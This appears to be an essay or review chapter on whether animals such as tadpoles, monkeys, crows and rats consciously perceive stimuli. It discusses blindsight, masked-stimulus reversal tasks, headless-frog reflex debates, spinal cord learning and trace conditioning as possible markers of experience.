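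If the monkeys had no experience of the rectangle, then an animal can learn from a visual cue without consciously seeing it, and a tadpole's learning to avoid red light would not show that it consciously sees the light. To argue otherwise, one would need a reason to think that tadpoles, unlike monkeys, can learn only from what they consciously see. If the monkeys were dimly aware of the rectangle, the experiment is weaker evidence that animals can learn from a cue without experiencing it, and learning may be better evidence of experience than it seems.

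### A version for tadpoles

A tadpole version would need a part of the visual field that works normally and a part that might not. Removing the tectum on one side would provide this, because each eye sends its fibres mainly to the opposite side of the brain. For the tail-eye experiment, the surgeon could leave one natural eye in place for comparison with the graft. Existing tadpole-tracking software could put a small spot to the animal's left or right, or near its tail, wherever it swam.

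The dish would have a left side, a right side and a third area, marked in the same way throughout. The tadpole would do two tasks:

1. In the localising task, a click starts every trial and a spot appears on one side. A few seconds later, a mild current comes on everywhere except the opposite side, so the tadpole has to swim away from the spot.
2. In the "nothing there" task, the click is the same but half of the trials are blank. On blank trials, only the third area is safe. When there is a spot, only the side opposite it is safe, as before.

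The experimenter would use identical spots in the two tasks and count only the tadpole's first choice before the current came on. The experimenter would also use very faint spots on the normal side, as Yoshida and Isa did. Some trials in the localising task should have the click but no spot or current, to measure where tadpoles go in response to the click alone. The tadpole has to signal "nothing there" with an action, because a tadpole that stays still may be resting or ill.

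Most of the equipment exists, but training is a serious obstacle. *Protocol for making an animal model of "blindsight" in macaque monkeys* (Takakuwa, Isa and colleagues, 2022) allows four weeks before surgery just to teach a monkey to look at a target. The thirsty monkeys get about 0.2 millilitres of water for each correct response and earn 100 to 300 millilitres a day, which takes 500 to 1,500 rewarded trials.

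There seems to be no established way to train a *Xenopus* tadpole with rewards. Food is a poor reward because hungry tadpoles learn badly. The remaining option is to train with shocks, but a tadpole can escape a shock without seeing, and testing it without shocks weakens what it has learned.

The "nothing there" response may be the hardest part to teach. Tadpoles learned to avoid red but not blue, so it is doubtful that they could learn an arbitrary rule, let alone one about the absence of a stimulus. They would also have to switch between two rules. The monkeys managed this, but the experimenters discarded the first 20 trials after each change in the proportion of blanks, to give the animals time to adjust.

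Yoshida and Isa used thousands of trials to separate sensitivity from bias, but an initial experiment in tadpoles could need far fewer. Monkey T's low yes-no score in the table comes from only 81 trials with a spot. If the effect in tadpoles were as large, about the same number could be enough to detect it, perhaps pooled across animals.

The tadpole would also have to learn quickly, because its visual system might change during the experiment. Its eyesight is still improving at this age, and its nerve fibres might grow into the remaining tectum, as they did in Ingle's frogs.

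Kato and colleagues' search task suggests an easier test, because it relies on what the animal does spontaneously. The experimenter could make one unmarked part of the dish safe from shocks and show a light whenever the tadpole entered it. The tadpole would be behaving like the monkeys if it learned the place equally well with the light on either side, but stopped searching when the light was on the unaffected side and kept searching when it was on the affected side. The test could use shocks alone as reinforcement, though it may be hard to tell when a tadpole has stopped searching.

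### What would the result mean?

Suppose a tadpole reliably swims away from spots on its affected side in the localising task but treats the same spots as blanks in the other task, and does not do this with faint spots on its normal side. This result would be good evidence that the tadpole uses light in at least two ways and that the injury affected one more than the other.

The same result in a tadpole would be evidence about experience only if the "nothing there" response is linked to experience. The evidence for that link is what people say and, in monkeys, that they have brains like ours and perform like human patients on the same task. A tadpole's brain is much less like a human's, so the evidence for the link is weaker. A machine could also produce the result, for example by using one sensor to find a spot and a less sensitive one to decide whether there was a spot at all.

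Still, a dissociation would be some evidence that uninjured tadpoles consciously see. If the affected side lacks whatever makes a person say "I saw it", the normal side presumably has it. In the tail-eye experiment, the same result would suggest that the graft can guide swimming without giving the tadpole the kind of vision its natural eye provides.

If the tadpole showed no dissociation, doing equally well at both tasks on the affected side, it might consciously see everything it responds to, or it might consciously see nothing, with a single unconscious process controlling both responses. If it never learned the "nothing there" response, the result would be better evidence about the training than about the tadpole's vision.

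### Are some animals naturally blindsighted?

Allen-Hermanson thinks some animals may be naturally blindsighted, meaning they use vision to guide behaviour but never have visual experience. His example is the common toad, which tries to catch small horizontal moving objects and freezes in response to larger ones. Frogs will also attack a plain black rectangle. They have a tectum but nothing comparable to the ventral stream, the pathway in the primate cortex that identifies objects. People with blindsight are likewise sensitive to movement, contrast and changes in lighting, but have trouble recognising complex shapes. Allen-Hermanson calls these thoughts about frogs and insects "merely suggestive".

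An animal's response to a simple shape is weak evidence that it does not experience the shape. A person may duck when a shadow passes overhead and also consciously see the shadow. The rectangle experiment shows which features of an object make a frog attack, but the frog may see other features that don't affect whether it attacks.

Blindsight may also be a poor model of a toad's vision, because it depends on what remains of a primate's visual system after damage to V1, whereas toads evolved to catch prey without a V1. Monkey T needed a contrast of about 0.6 to locate targets reliably in the affected half of its visual field, compared with about 0.1 in the normal half. The monkeys that Sepe and colleagues tested could hardly look directly at a spot in the blind area a few weeks after surgery, and Yoshida and Isa's monkeys took about eight weeks to recover their accuracy.

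The main evidence that G.Y. lacks visual experience in his blind half is that he denies having it, and answers differently when the same kind of stimulus is in his normal half. A toad can't deny seeing anything, and it has no sighted half for comparison. Without such evidence, calling the toad naturally blindsighted only restates the hypothesis that it responds to light without visual experience.

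Allen-Hermanson predicts that animals with no consciousness at all should be unable to learn his combined task, including its first stage of sorting trials into "something" and "nothing". But Yoshida and Isa's monkeys could tell spots from blanks better than chance in the supposedly blind half of their visual field. If they did this unconsciously, an unconscious animal might be able to learn the first stage too, and a toad that learned it could still be naturally blindsighted.

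## Can the behaviour of an uninjured animal reveal which stimuli it consciously saw?

A monkey that presses "absent" when an object was there may have seen nothing, or may be cautious about pressing "present". Moshe Shay Ben-Haim, a psychologist at Yale, and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem by not asking their monkeys whether they had seen anything. They looked for a task in which people do one thing when they consciously see a stimulus and the opposite when they don't, then gave monkeys the same task.

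Psychologists had already devised such tasks for people. Crump and Birch (2022), in *The Interplay of Neural and Behavioural Evidence*, describe one in which an experimenter shows the word "SPICE" and then asks for a different word beginning with "SPI". People who saw the word clearly tend to follow the rule and answer with a word such as "SPIKE". When the word appears too briefly to see, people tend to answer "SPICE", because the word still influences them but they don't know to avoid it. Ben-Haim and colleagues call this kind of reversal a double dissociation.

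### The star and the treasure chests

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that needs no words. Thirty-six people looked at two treasure chests on a screen. On each trial a star appeared at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. When the star was easy to see, people quickly learned to pick the opposite chest. In another condition, a mask hid the star after 17 or 33 milliseconds, and people reported that they had not seen it. They picked the rewarded chest less than half the time (p = 0.021), so the star was drawing them to the wrong one.

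Rhesus macaques did the same. They learned to avoid the clearly visible star, but after the masked star they chose correctly on only 43.5% of trials (p = 0.00018) and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. If the p value comes from a simple comparison with guessing, the monkeys made roughly 800 of these choices, with about 50 fewer correct than expected from guessing.

Another task measured how quickly monkeys and people found a target on the left or right of a screen. The monkeys got a reward for looking at it. Just before the target appeared, a star appeared on the opposite side or, in baseline trials, stars appeared on both sides and gave no clue. Compared with the baseline, monkeys and people found the target faster after a star that lasted 250 milliseconds and more slowly after one that lasted 17 or 33 milliseconds. Across all seven experiments, Ben-Haim and colleagues tested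 four macaques and 145 people.

### Why a reversal is more informative than a weaker response

To be wrong more than half the time, a monkey must detect the star and respond to it in the wrong way. If a brief star only gave the monkeys less information, they would score slightly above chance, or at chance if it was too brief to detect. Most other causes of poor performance also lead to chance scores. A monkey that is bored, fails to detect the star, or always picks the left chest will be right half the time, as long as the reward is equally often on each side.

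The reversal is therefore good evidence of at least two influences on the monkeys' choices, a pull towards the star and a learned rule to avoid it, but weaker evidence that one of them is conscious. Suppose a monkey would score 50% by chance, and the pull always lowers its score by 7 percentage points, while the rule adds nothing after a 17-millisecond star and 45 points after a 250-millisecond one. The monkey will score 43% with the brief star and 88% with the long one. This pattern requires only that the star be shown for longer to trigger the rule than to trigger the pull.

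Timing can also reverse the effect of a cue without any change in awareness. A flash briefly makes people quicker to look at the place where it appeared, but soon afterwards it makes them slower. Psychologists call this slowing inhibition of return. In *To look or not to look*, cues that people did not consciously see attracted their eyes when the target followed 33 or 50 milliseconds later, and repelled them when it followed after 100 milliseconds. A star that lasts 250 milliseconds begins well before the target that follows it, so inhibition of return might explain some of the benefit, but probably not all of it. The monkeys had to learn to use the long star, whereas inhibition of return would have helped them from the first trial.

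Masking can introduce other differences between the displays. *Dissociating the capture of attention from saccade activation by subliminal abrupt onsets* reports a similar contrast in people who had to look away from a target. Visible cues had the reverse of their usual effect, but subliminal cues did not. However, the subliminal display also had a second flash on the other side, which could have caused the difference.

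### Did the controls rule out signal strength?

The most serious rival explanation is that a long star is a stronger signal, and therefore easier to learn from, whether or not anyone experiences it. Crump and Birch, in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*, describe how Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to exclude this with two further experiments on people:

- They told some participants about the masked stars partway through the experiment. Many then reported seeing the stars and did nearly as well as people who had the long star, though the display had not changed.
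- They told other participants at the start that the star predicted the opposite side, so there was nothing to learn. These people did better than chance when they reported seeing the star, and worse than chance when they reported not seeing it.

These results make it unlikely that the star's duration alone determines what people do, but they do not rule out differences in signal strength inside the brain. Someone who knows about the star can attend to it, which tends to strengthen the brain's response. That response also varies from trial to trial, so people probably report seeing the star when the response happens to be strong. In the experiment with the late announcement, many people could see the masked stars once they knew to look for them. Before that, they might have had a faint experience of a star that they did not notice or remember.

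The monkeys had no equivalent of either control. Crump and Birch point out that the argument therefore depends on an analogy: if signal strength can't explain the reversal in people, it probably can't in macaques either. They find this persuasive, but only because macaque brains are so similar to human brains, which already makes it very plausible that macaques are conscious. The argument would be much weaker for a bee or a crab, whose brains are very different from ours, and for a tadpole, although a tadpole is at least a vertebrate.

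An experimenter could approximate the announcement for monkeys by showing the star for a long time at first and then shortening the display very gradually, so that they knew where and when to look. If a monkey then learned to avoid a 33-millisecond star that had previously lured it, duration alone could not explain the change. But the long practice might have strengthened the signal, so this control would still be weaker than telling a person.

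Robert Hampton, a psychologist who helped run the earlier masking experiment on monkeys, published a commentary on the study, *Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021). He praises the experiments but denies that they demonstrate a double dissociation, which in his view requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes. Ben-Haim and colleagues changed only how long the star lasted and measured the effect on one kind of task. Hampton's objection is partly about terminology, but it also helps explain why signal strength is so hard to rule out. When only the duration varies, anything that increases with it, including signal strength, could be the cause.

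Hampton mainly objects that the study has no theory of what consciousness does. People can learn complicated motor skills and the rules of an artificial grammar without being conscious of what they have learned, so it is puzzling that they should need consciousness "simply to look away from a star". Until someone explains this, he thinks, the macaques' reversal is one more of the many known similarities between monkeys and people.

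Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, goes further and calls the argument circular. The task is thought to measure awareness because of what people say about it, but using it on animals assumes that an animal that behaves like a person also feels like one, which is the question at issue. "Circular" seems too strong. If the monkeys had learned from the masked star, or ignored it, the result would have counted against the idea that their vision divides in the same way as ours. Neither happened, so the experiment provides some support for that idea. But it supports a similarity in how monkeys and people process the star, and someone who doubts that experience accompanies such processing in monkeys has little reason to change their mind.

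### Looking for the same threshold in many tasks

Crump and Birch propose a way to rely less on the analogy with people. An experimenter would vary the duration or contrast of a stimulus in small steps and look for a sudden change in how the animal performs. If the effect of the star reversed at about 50 milliseconds, the experimenter would test whether other abilities also appear at about that duration. These would be abilities that seem to require conscious perception in people, such as learning across a gap in time or recognising by touch something they have only seen. The idea comes from Birch's hypothesis that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier.

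If only signal strength mattered, we might expect easy tasks to need a shorter stimulus than hard ones. A shared threshold would instead suggest that all the abilities depend on a single process that either happens or doesn't. That would be an important discovery about the animal, even if its brain were unlike a human's.

A threshold shared by every task on the list might still not reveal anything about experience. For example, every task could require the animal to store the stimulus briefly, and the animal would then fail them all when the stimulus was too short to store. Some theorists think that consciousness is making information widely available in this way, and they would count the shared threshold as strong evidence. Others could accept that the threshold exists but deny that it shows which stimuli the animal consciously saw.

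The method is also demanding, because experimenters would have to find a mask that works for the species and use it to test many abilities. Crump and Birch doubt the method would work for snails, earthworms or sea slugs, which may have too few of these abilities to test, but they add that such animals might still be conscious.

### Crows that signal yes and no

Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist at the University of Tübingen, took a different approach with two colleagues in 2020. They trained two carrion crows to signal whether a faint grey square had appeared on a screen, and recorded from neurons in the birds' brains while they did so. The square appeared on half of the trials. After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a red or blue cue told the crow how to answer:

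| | Red cue | Blue cue |
|---|---|---|
| The grey square appeared | Move the head | Stay still |
| The screen was blank | Stay still | Move the head |

The coloured cue prevents the crow from choosing its movement in advance. Nieder (2022) explains in *In search for consciousness in animals* that in many tasks with a delay, an animal doesn't need to remember the stimulus, because it can prepare its response as soon as the stimulus appears and then wait. In this experiment, the crow had to remember something about the square, or its absence, until the cue came.

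The crows were almost always right when the square was bright. The experimenters then made it so faint that the birds signalled its presence only about half the time. They recorded from 480 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, a region of the bird forebrain whose role is similar to that of the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Some neurons responded to the square's brightness, whatever the crow later answered. Others fired differently before a "yes" than before a "no", even when the squares were equally faint.

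Nieder and colleagues took the second set of neurons as a sign of the crow's conscious perception. They concluded that an animal can have sensory consciousness without a mammal's layered cortex. If they are right, a tadpole could have it too.

But a crow might give different answers to identical squares without experiencing any of them. Gutfreund argues that the crows were making a perceptual decision, settling on one answer when the evidence was unclear. Any animal that does this must have some brain activity that differs between the two answers. Finding that activity shows how the crow's brain represents its decision, which Gutfreund regards as an important achievement. However, we would expect the same activity whether or not the crow experienced the square. A change in the crow's criterion for answering "yes" could also produce different answers to the same square.

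### Is a trained response a report?

The two crows needed 26,000 and 41,000 training trials to learn the task. Crump and Birch ask whether a head movement learned this way reports an experience or is just a well-practised response to a stimulus the bird registers unconsciously. Even a "stop" signal that people do not consciously see can make them hold back a movement, which is a bit like a crow staying still. But the crows' task was more complicated, and the 2.5-second delay makes an unconscious response less likely, at least if crows resemble people in this respect.

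A trained response can still count as a report. A person who presses a button in an experiment also learned which button to press. Unlike a trained animal, though, a person learns this from a sentence or two and can immediately give the same answer in another way, by pressing a different button, nodding or writing it down. Crump and Birch suggest that this flexibility, more than language itself, makes people such good subjects.

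Experimenters could test whether a crow's answers are flexible. After training the crow to report grey squares with head movements, they could teach it to use "yes" and "no" keys with bright squares, then see whether it immediately used them correctly with faint ones. They could also replace the square with a sound. If the crow signalled "yes" to the sound without further training, it would seem to have learned to report whether anything was there, but if it needed retraining, it would seem to have learned only about grey squares. Flexible answers would be better evidence that the information is widely available to the crow, though an unconscious process could still make it available.

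Another approach requires no trained report. In *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli*, experimenters showed a different picture to each eye, such as a face and a taco. People who look at such a pair see one picture for a while and then the other. Each picture contained a small spot that jumped around, and people's eyes followed the spot in whichever picture they were seeing. The experimenters used these eye movements to infer what six people reported seeing, with an average accuracy of 93%. They then used the same method on two monkeys that had never learned to report what they saw.

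This method avoids the worry about thousands of training trials, but it depends on human reports to establish what the eye movements mean. Crump and Birch raise a further difficulty with such methods, comparing the eye movements to a barometer, which falls before a storm without being part of it. The eye movements might likewise reflect visual processing that comes before conscious perception. In people, the experience usually follows that processing, but the experiment was supposed to find out whether it does in another species.

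### Attempts in other species

Ben-Haim told Yale Daily News (*Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys*, 2021) that his team had first tried the experiments on dogs. The monkeys learned quickly, so their results came out first, while the work with dogs continued. The team also planned to test fish.

The evidence from rats is less encouraging. Crump and Birch cite two studies, from 2018 and 2019, in which masked stimuli did not reliably affect rats as they affect people. This might be because rats lack the human division between conscious and unconscious vision, or because a mask designed for human eyes works poorly on rats. More species can do the simpler task of using a cue to predict where a target will appear. According to *Affect-Driven Attention Biases as Animal Welfare Indicators*, this task has worked with macaques, rats and chickens.

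Bumblebees may have shown one of the abilities on Crump and Birch's list. In a 2020 experiment that Crump and Birch describe, bees learned to approach either a sphere or a cube that they could see but not touch. In the dark, where they could only touch the shapes, they spent more time on the one that had earned them a reward. Information can therefore pass from a bee's vision to its sense of touch, but the experiment did not compare clearly visible shapes with subliminal ones, so it doesn't show that the bees needed to see the shape consciously.

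Nieder's 2022 review gives the least support to the idea that tadpoles have experience. He proposes working memory and voluntary attention as signs of consciousness, and treats them as necessary for it, though perhaps not sufficient. He concludes that mammals and birds clearly have both abilities, and that some bony fish, and possibly honeybees, have elementary forms of them, but that amphibians show no sign of either.

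Using working memory to judge whether an animal consciously saw a stimulus relies on a strong assumption. An animal might briefly experience a light but be unable to keep it in mind for even a second. Nieder acknowledges that researchers also dispute whether working memory is always conscious in people. An animal can also have working memory but fail to show it because nobody has found a task that it will learn, which is a particular concern with tadpoles.

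### Could a tadpole take the star test?

The star test works because a flash attracts a monkey's attention, while the rule requires the monkey to look the other way. Tadpoles swerve away from approaching dots, so their rule would have to require swimming towards the side the dot came from. A dot would approach from the left or right, and a few seconds later a mild current would start everywhere except on that side. If the dot was clearly visible, the tadpole should learn to swim there. If a faint dot triggered the swerve but the tadpole could not use it to follow the learned rule, the tadpole would choose the wrong side more often than chance.

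Varying the dot's contrast would be better than varying its duration, because a dot that lasts 17 milliseconds has no time to approach. The baseline would be a pair of dots, one from each side. Since a tadpole can't be asked to look at a central point, tracking software could wait to release the dots until the tadpole was in the middle of the dish and facing a suitable direction.

If the effect were the size of the macaques' (43.5% correct instead of 50%), the experiment would need about 460 choices for a four-in-five chance of detecting it. With six shock-free probes a day and one choice in each, that is a day's work from almost 80 tadpoles, even before allowing for those that never learn. This is feasible, but a tadpole could fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with experience:

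| Result | Possible reasons |
|---|---|
| It never learns to swim towards a clear dot | It is hungry or too young, it learns slowly, or it cannot override the swerve |
| A faint dot has no effect | The dot is too faint for its eyes, or it was attending to something else |
| A faint dot helps it slightly | It can follow the rule with a weak signal, whether or not it experiences the dot |

The tadpoles will most likely fail to learn the rule, because it goes against their natural response, as avoiding blue light may have done. The acuity test with flickering bars would help to rule out poor eyesight as the cause, as long as the experimenters used it on the same animals at the same age.

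If the tadpole passed, we would know that it needs less contrast to swerve than to apply its learned rule. That would not be very surprising in an animal with a fast escape response and slow learning. As with the blindsight test, the result would be weaker evidence about awareness than the same result in a macaque.

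## Which kinds of learning count as evidence, given what a spinal cord can learn?

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on frogs whose heads he had cut off. The spinal cord of such a frog can still move its limbs. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the best-known experiment as later textbooks taught it:

1. Hang the frog from a hook and touch its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. It wipes the acid away with one foot.
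2. Rinse the frog and wait five minutes.
3. Cut off that foot and put acid on the same thigh. The frog usually wipes with its other foot, or rubs its thigh against something nearby.

Pflüger thought the frog was choosing a new means to the same end. He took this as a sign of consciousness and concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own.

The philosopher Rudolph Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system could have learned these movements before the frog lost its head. Klein finds this reply weak, because headless frogs cope with situations they can hardly have met before. If someone lays such a frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes. But this doesn't require a purpose either, because a cord that combined signals about the acid's location with signals about joint angles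 could handle an unfamiliar posture.

Lotze was at least right that a spinal cord can retain the effects of training. *Metaplasticity and behavior* describes animals that were rewarded with food for strengthening a spinal reflex. After long training, the reflex stayed strong even when the experimenters cut the cord off from the brain.

### Two arguments from one frog

The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley accepted Pflüger's results but drew the opposite conclusion in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). A man whose spinal cord is cut in the middle of the back can't feel a burn on his feet, yet tickling his soles makes his legs draw up. Huxley inferred that the part of the cord below the injury has no consciousness, and that the same is probably true of a frog. A frog with a severed cord still wipes off acid, and switches to the other leg if the first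 is held. So an animal can act as if it had a purpose without being conscious.

Physiologists also removed the brain piece by piece to find out what each part contributed. The table combines results that Huxley and Klein report.

| What is left | What the frog can still do |
|---|---|
| Spinal cord only | Wipe off acid and switch legs, but not breathe or turn over |
| Cord and medulla, the lowest part of the brain | Breathe, and turn over when placed on its back |
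| Cord, medulla and cerebellum | Swim, and jump when something irritates its skin |
| Everything except the cerebral hemispheres | Keep its balance on a slowly turning hand, and jump around a book that stands between it and the light |

The last frog still has its optic lobes (the optic tectum). Huxley wrote in 1870 that such a frog can see. In 1874 he wrote that it "sees nothing", and in the same passage described it avoiding the book. He seems to have changed what he meant by "see", since the frog's abilities were much the same in both accounts.

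Pflüger and Huxley agreed about what headless frogs do, but argued in opposite directions:

- **Pflüger:** Purposive behaviour is a sign of consciousness. A headless frog behaves purposively. So it is probably conscious.
- **Huxley:** A cord without a brain is not conscious. A headless frog behaves purposively. So purposive behaviour does not require consciousness.

More experiments on what headless frogs can do would support only the step that the two arguments share. Choosing between them requires a reason to accept the first step of one or the other. Huxley's reason is that people with spinal injuries say they feel nothing below the injury. But speech is controlled from above the injury, so if the lower cord had experiences of its own, the patient would not know about them. Huxley admitted this, writing of anyone who believed the cord was conscious that "there is no means of driving him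 from his position by logic". He still thought that nobody should believe in something without evidence.

That is a reasonable rule, but Pflüger's side thought the wiping was evidence. George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who repeated the experiments, claimed that he could find any behavioural sign of sensation in a headless frog. Then either headless frogs have sensations, or behaviour gives us no reason to think that intact animals do. William James wrote in 1890 that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity".

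Klein argues that no experiment ended the dispute. Physiologists sided with Huxley because explaining behaviour by reflexes proved scientifically productive, which is a poor reason to be sure that a frog's spinal cord feels nothing.

Lewes's dilemma has a weak point, however. The table shows that headless frogs lose many abilities, so a sign of experience could be something only an intact animal can do. It would also need an independent link to experience, and the obvious place to look for one is in people, who can report what they were aware of. Recent work on learning follows this strategy.

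### What can a rat's spinal cord learn?

An isolated spinal cord can learn, so learning alone may not be evidence of experience. In the early 1960s, Adrian Horridge gave headless insects a shock whenever a leg dropped, and they learned to hold it up. Grau, Barstow and Joynes adapted the method to rats in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord* (1998).

The experimenters cut the cord high in the back, which disconnects the brain from the part of the cord that controls the hind legs. Training starts one day after surgery, according to *Metaplasticity and behavior*. In the apparatus described in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, the rat rests in a tube with its hind legs hanging down and a wire taped to one paw. When the leg is extended, the wire touches salt water and completes a circuit that turns on a shock to a muscle in the leg. The shock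 makes the leg bend, which lifts the wire out of the water and ends the shock.

A reflex alone would make the leg bend after each shock and then drop again. Over a 30-minute session, the rats instead come to keep the leg bent for longer, so they receive less shock. To find out whether this depends on the connection between the leg's position and the shock, the experimenters use a yoked control and train rats in threes. The master rat controls its own shocks, the yoked rat gets a shock whenever the master does, and the third gets none. *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* summarises what happens when all three later get the chance to control the shock:

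| Rat | During training | When it later controls the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Learns to keep its leg bent | Learns again, faster than the unshocked rat |
| Yoked | Does not learn | Still does not learn |
| Unshocked | Receives no shocks | Learns at the ordinary rate |

The yoked rat received as many shocks as the master rat, so the number of shocks can't explain the difference between them. The yoked rat's difficulty also lasts for more than 24 hours. The cord therefore retains some trace of whether earlier shocks depended on the leg's position.

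*Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews other abilities of the isolated cord. It can learn to associate one stimulus with another, and it responds differently to regular and irregular series of shocks. After weeks of training, cats with severed cords can step on a treadmill again. If a paw repeatedly hits an obstacle at the same point in the step, the leg lifts higher and keeps doing so for several steps after the obstacle is gone.

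The rats' learning was still limited. They only had to prolong a movement that the shock already caused, and the leg had only two relevant positions. The cord might have done this by connecting the shock with the stretch signals from an extended leg, without representing what the movement would achieve. Tadpoles in the colour test do more, because they respond to a light and avoid the red half even in the probes, when there is no shock.

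If an isolated spinal cord has no experience, then an animal can learn to reduce its exposure to shock without feeling the shock, and passing a test that requires only this is no evidence of experience. But it is an assumption that the cord has no experience, and Huxley made the same assumption about the frog. Someone who agrees with Pflüger could say that the rat's cord learns because it feels. The assumption is plausible, because nothing else about an isolated cord suggests experience and patients report none, but the learning experiments do not test it.

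### Trace conditioning

In delay conditioning, a signal such as a tone is still on when the event it predicts begins. In trace conditioning, the signal stops before the event begins, so the animal's nervous system has to retain something about the signal during the gap.

Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning in people in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998). Volunteers watched a silent film while one sound predicted a puff of air to the eye and another did not. Those who learned the difference blinked more at the first sound. Afterwards, all the volunteers answered a questionnaire that tested whether they had noticed how the sounds and puffs were related. In delay conditioning, people learned whether or not they had noticed, but in trace conditioning, with a gap of half a second or one second between sound and puff, they learned only if they had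 noticed. People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus learned in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning.

The result made trace conditioning a popular candidate for a sign of consciousness in animals, but everyone in the experiment could hear the sounds. Those who failed didn't know that a particular sound predicted the puff, but they may still have experienced the sound. The experiment therefore links trace conditioning to knowing that stimuli are related. It doesn't show whether a tadpole experiences a light, because an animal could have vivid experiences without noticing any relation between them.

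It is also doubtful that people need awareness for trace conditioning. In *Humans can learn new information during sleep*, Arzi and colleagues (2012) played tones to sleeping people, each followed by a pleasant or unpleasant smell. The sleepers came to sniff more deeply after tones that had preceded pleasant smells, and still did so after waking, although they did not remember the tones. Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) found that some patients diagnosed as vegetative showed trace conditioning, while healthy people under a general anaesthetic did not. Those patients may have had some undetected awareness, so their learning is harder to interpret than the sleepers'.

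The contrast with delay conditioning is uncertain too. Mertens and Engelhard (2020) reviewed 41 studies that claimed to test whether people can learn to fear a stimulus without noticing what it predicts. Better studies were less likely to find such learning, and the reviewers found no convincing evidence for it. If they are right, even some simple learning normally goes with awareness in people. Awareness would then not distinguish trace conditioning from delay conditioning, and the cord's ability to learn would be harder to reconcile with the human results. Their review concerned fear, though, and learned blinking may work differently.

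Paula Droege and colleagues (2021) point out that the silent film distracted Clark and Squire's volunteers, which may have kept some of them from both noticing the relation and learning it. They argue that trace conditioning is too widespread among animals to indicate consciousness by itself. They propose a stricter test of whether distraction stops an animal from learning across a gap when it otherwise could. If it does, the learning depends on something like attention, though attention and experience may also occur without each other.

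### Rapid reversal

In reversal learning, an animal first learns that A is good and B is bad, and then the experimenter swaps them. *Learning rapidly about the relevance of visual cues requires conscious awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2018) tested something similar in people. A cue indicated where a target would appear, and the experimenters occasionally reversed its meaning. Both visible and masked cues affected how quickly people responded, but people adjusted to the reversals only when they were aware of the cues. In a second experiment, which measured eye movements, people adjusted to changes in the cue's reliability only when they were aware of the cue.

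This result is more relevant to the tadpole than Clark and Squire's, because it concerns awareness of the stimulus itself. Like the experiments with the star and the treasure chests, it has the weakness that a masked cue is also a weaker signal.

Speed alone is also poor evidence in another species. Suppose an animal's expectation of reward from A is a number V, and after each trial a simple rule updates it:

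V(new) = V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 if a reward came and 0 if not, and α is the learning rate. If V starts at 1 and the rewards stop, V after n trials is (1 − α)ⁿ. V takes 14 trials to fall below one half when α is 0.05, and two when α is 0.3. So a learner that adjusts only one number, V, can reverse quickly if it learns quickly in general. An animal that got better at reversing with each swap would be more impressive, because this rule predicts no improvement when α is fixed. Even that improvement might only mean that the animal adjusts its learning rate.

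In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* (2023), Lina Skora and her colleagues tested whether people can learn which action to take in response to a symbol they do not consciously see. Mathias Pessiglione and others had found in 2008 that people can. Skora's team first repeated the 2008 method and obtained apparent learning, but could not establish that all the participants had been unaware of the symbols. They then adjusted the display for each person, checked awareness on every trial, and found evidence that no unconscious learning occurred.

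Their result is hard to reconcile with what the rats learned. If learning from the consequences of one's actions always required awareness, a severed spinal cord would have to be aware. A more likely explanation is that people have several learning systems, and the one they use to choose a response to a symbol depends on awareness, while a cord can learn about the position of a leg in another way. If so, the finding that people need awareness for a task doesn't show that every animal does. A tadpole might learn to avoid red with a system more like the cord's. The monkeys that learned from a rectangle in the affected half of their visual field may also have done so without being aware of the rectangle, although they could have been dimly aware of it.

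### Learning across the senses

Another proposed sign of experience is the ability to connect information from different senses, on the theory that unconscious processing keeps the senses separate and experience brings them together. Faivre and colleagues (2014) found some support for a limited role for awareness. People could unconsciously compare a written digit with a spoken one, but only after practising on digits they consciously perceived.

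Other findings count against it. Scott and colleagues (2018) reported that people learned new associations between spoken names and written professions when both were too weak to perceive consciously. If this is right, awareness isn't necessary even for learning new connections between senses. But as Skora's replication showed, claims of unconscious learning depend heavily on how well experimenters checked for awareness, so this one needs the same scrutiny.

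How an animal uses the two senses also matters. When faint stripes and a faint click together change a tadpole's speed, the two signals may simply be adding up in the tectum. Bumblebees seem to recognise by touch objects they have only seen, which requires information learned through one sense to guide behaviour through another. This ability is stronger evidence than the tadpole's response that information is widely available in the animal's brain.

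In their 2022 review of brain-imaging and recording studies, Liad Mudrik and Leon Deouell concluded that people can hold some information in memory about stimuli they do not consciously perceive, but found no good evidence that people can unconsciously integrate whole scenes or sentences. This suggests that trace conditioning is a weaker sign of experience than is often assumed, but leaves open how much integration people can do without awareness.

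### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who developed their theory in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), don't rely on any one of these abilities. They look for a package, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal that has it can:

- learn about new stimuli and new actions that do not already trigger a reflex,
- learn about combinations, such as a red square with a particular smell, as distinct from their parts,
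- learn across a gap in time,
- use something it has already learned as the basis for learning something else, which psychologists call second-order conditioning,
- quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus.

The learning is "unlimited" because an animal can learn far more associations in its lifetime than it will need. Ginsburg and Jablonka started with features they thought most consciousness researchers would accept, including attention, the integration of information over time and a distinction between self and world. They argue that a system able to do everything in the package would need all of these features, which would make the package a marker of consciousness. They think the package appeared in several groups of animals, beginning in the Cambrian period. An animal that lacks it might still be conscious.

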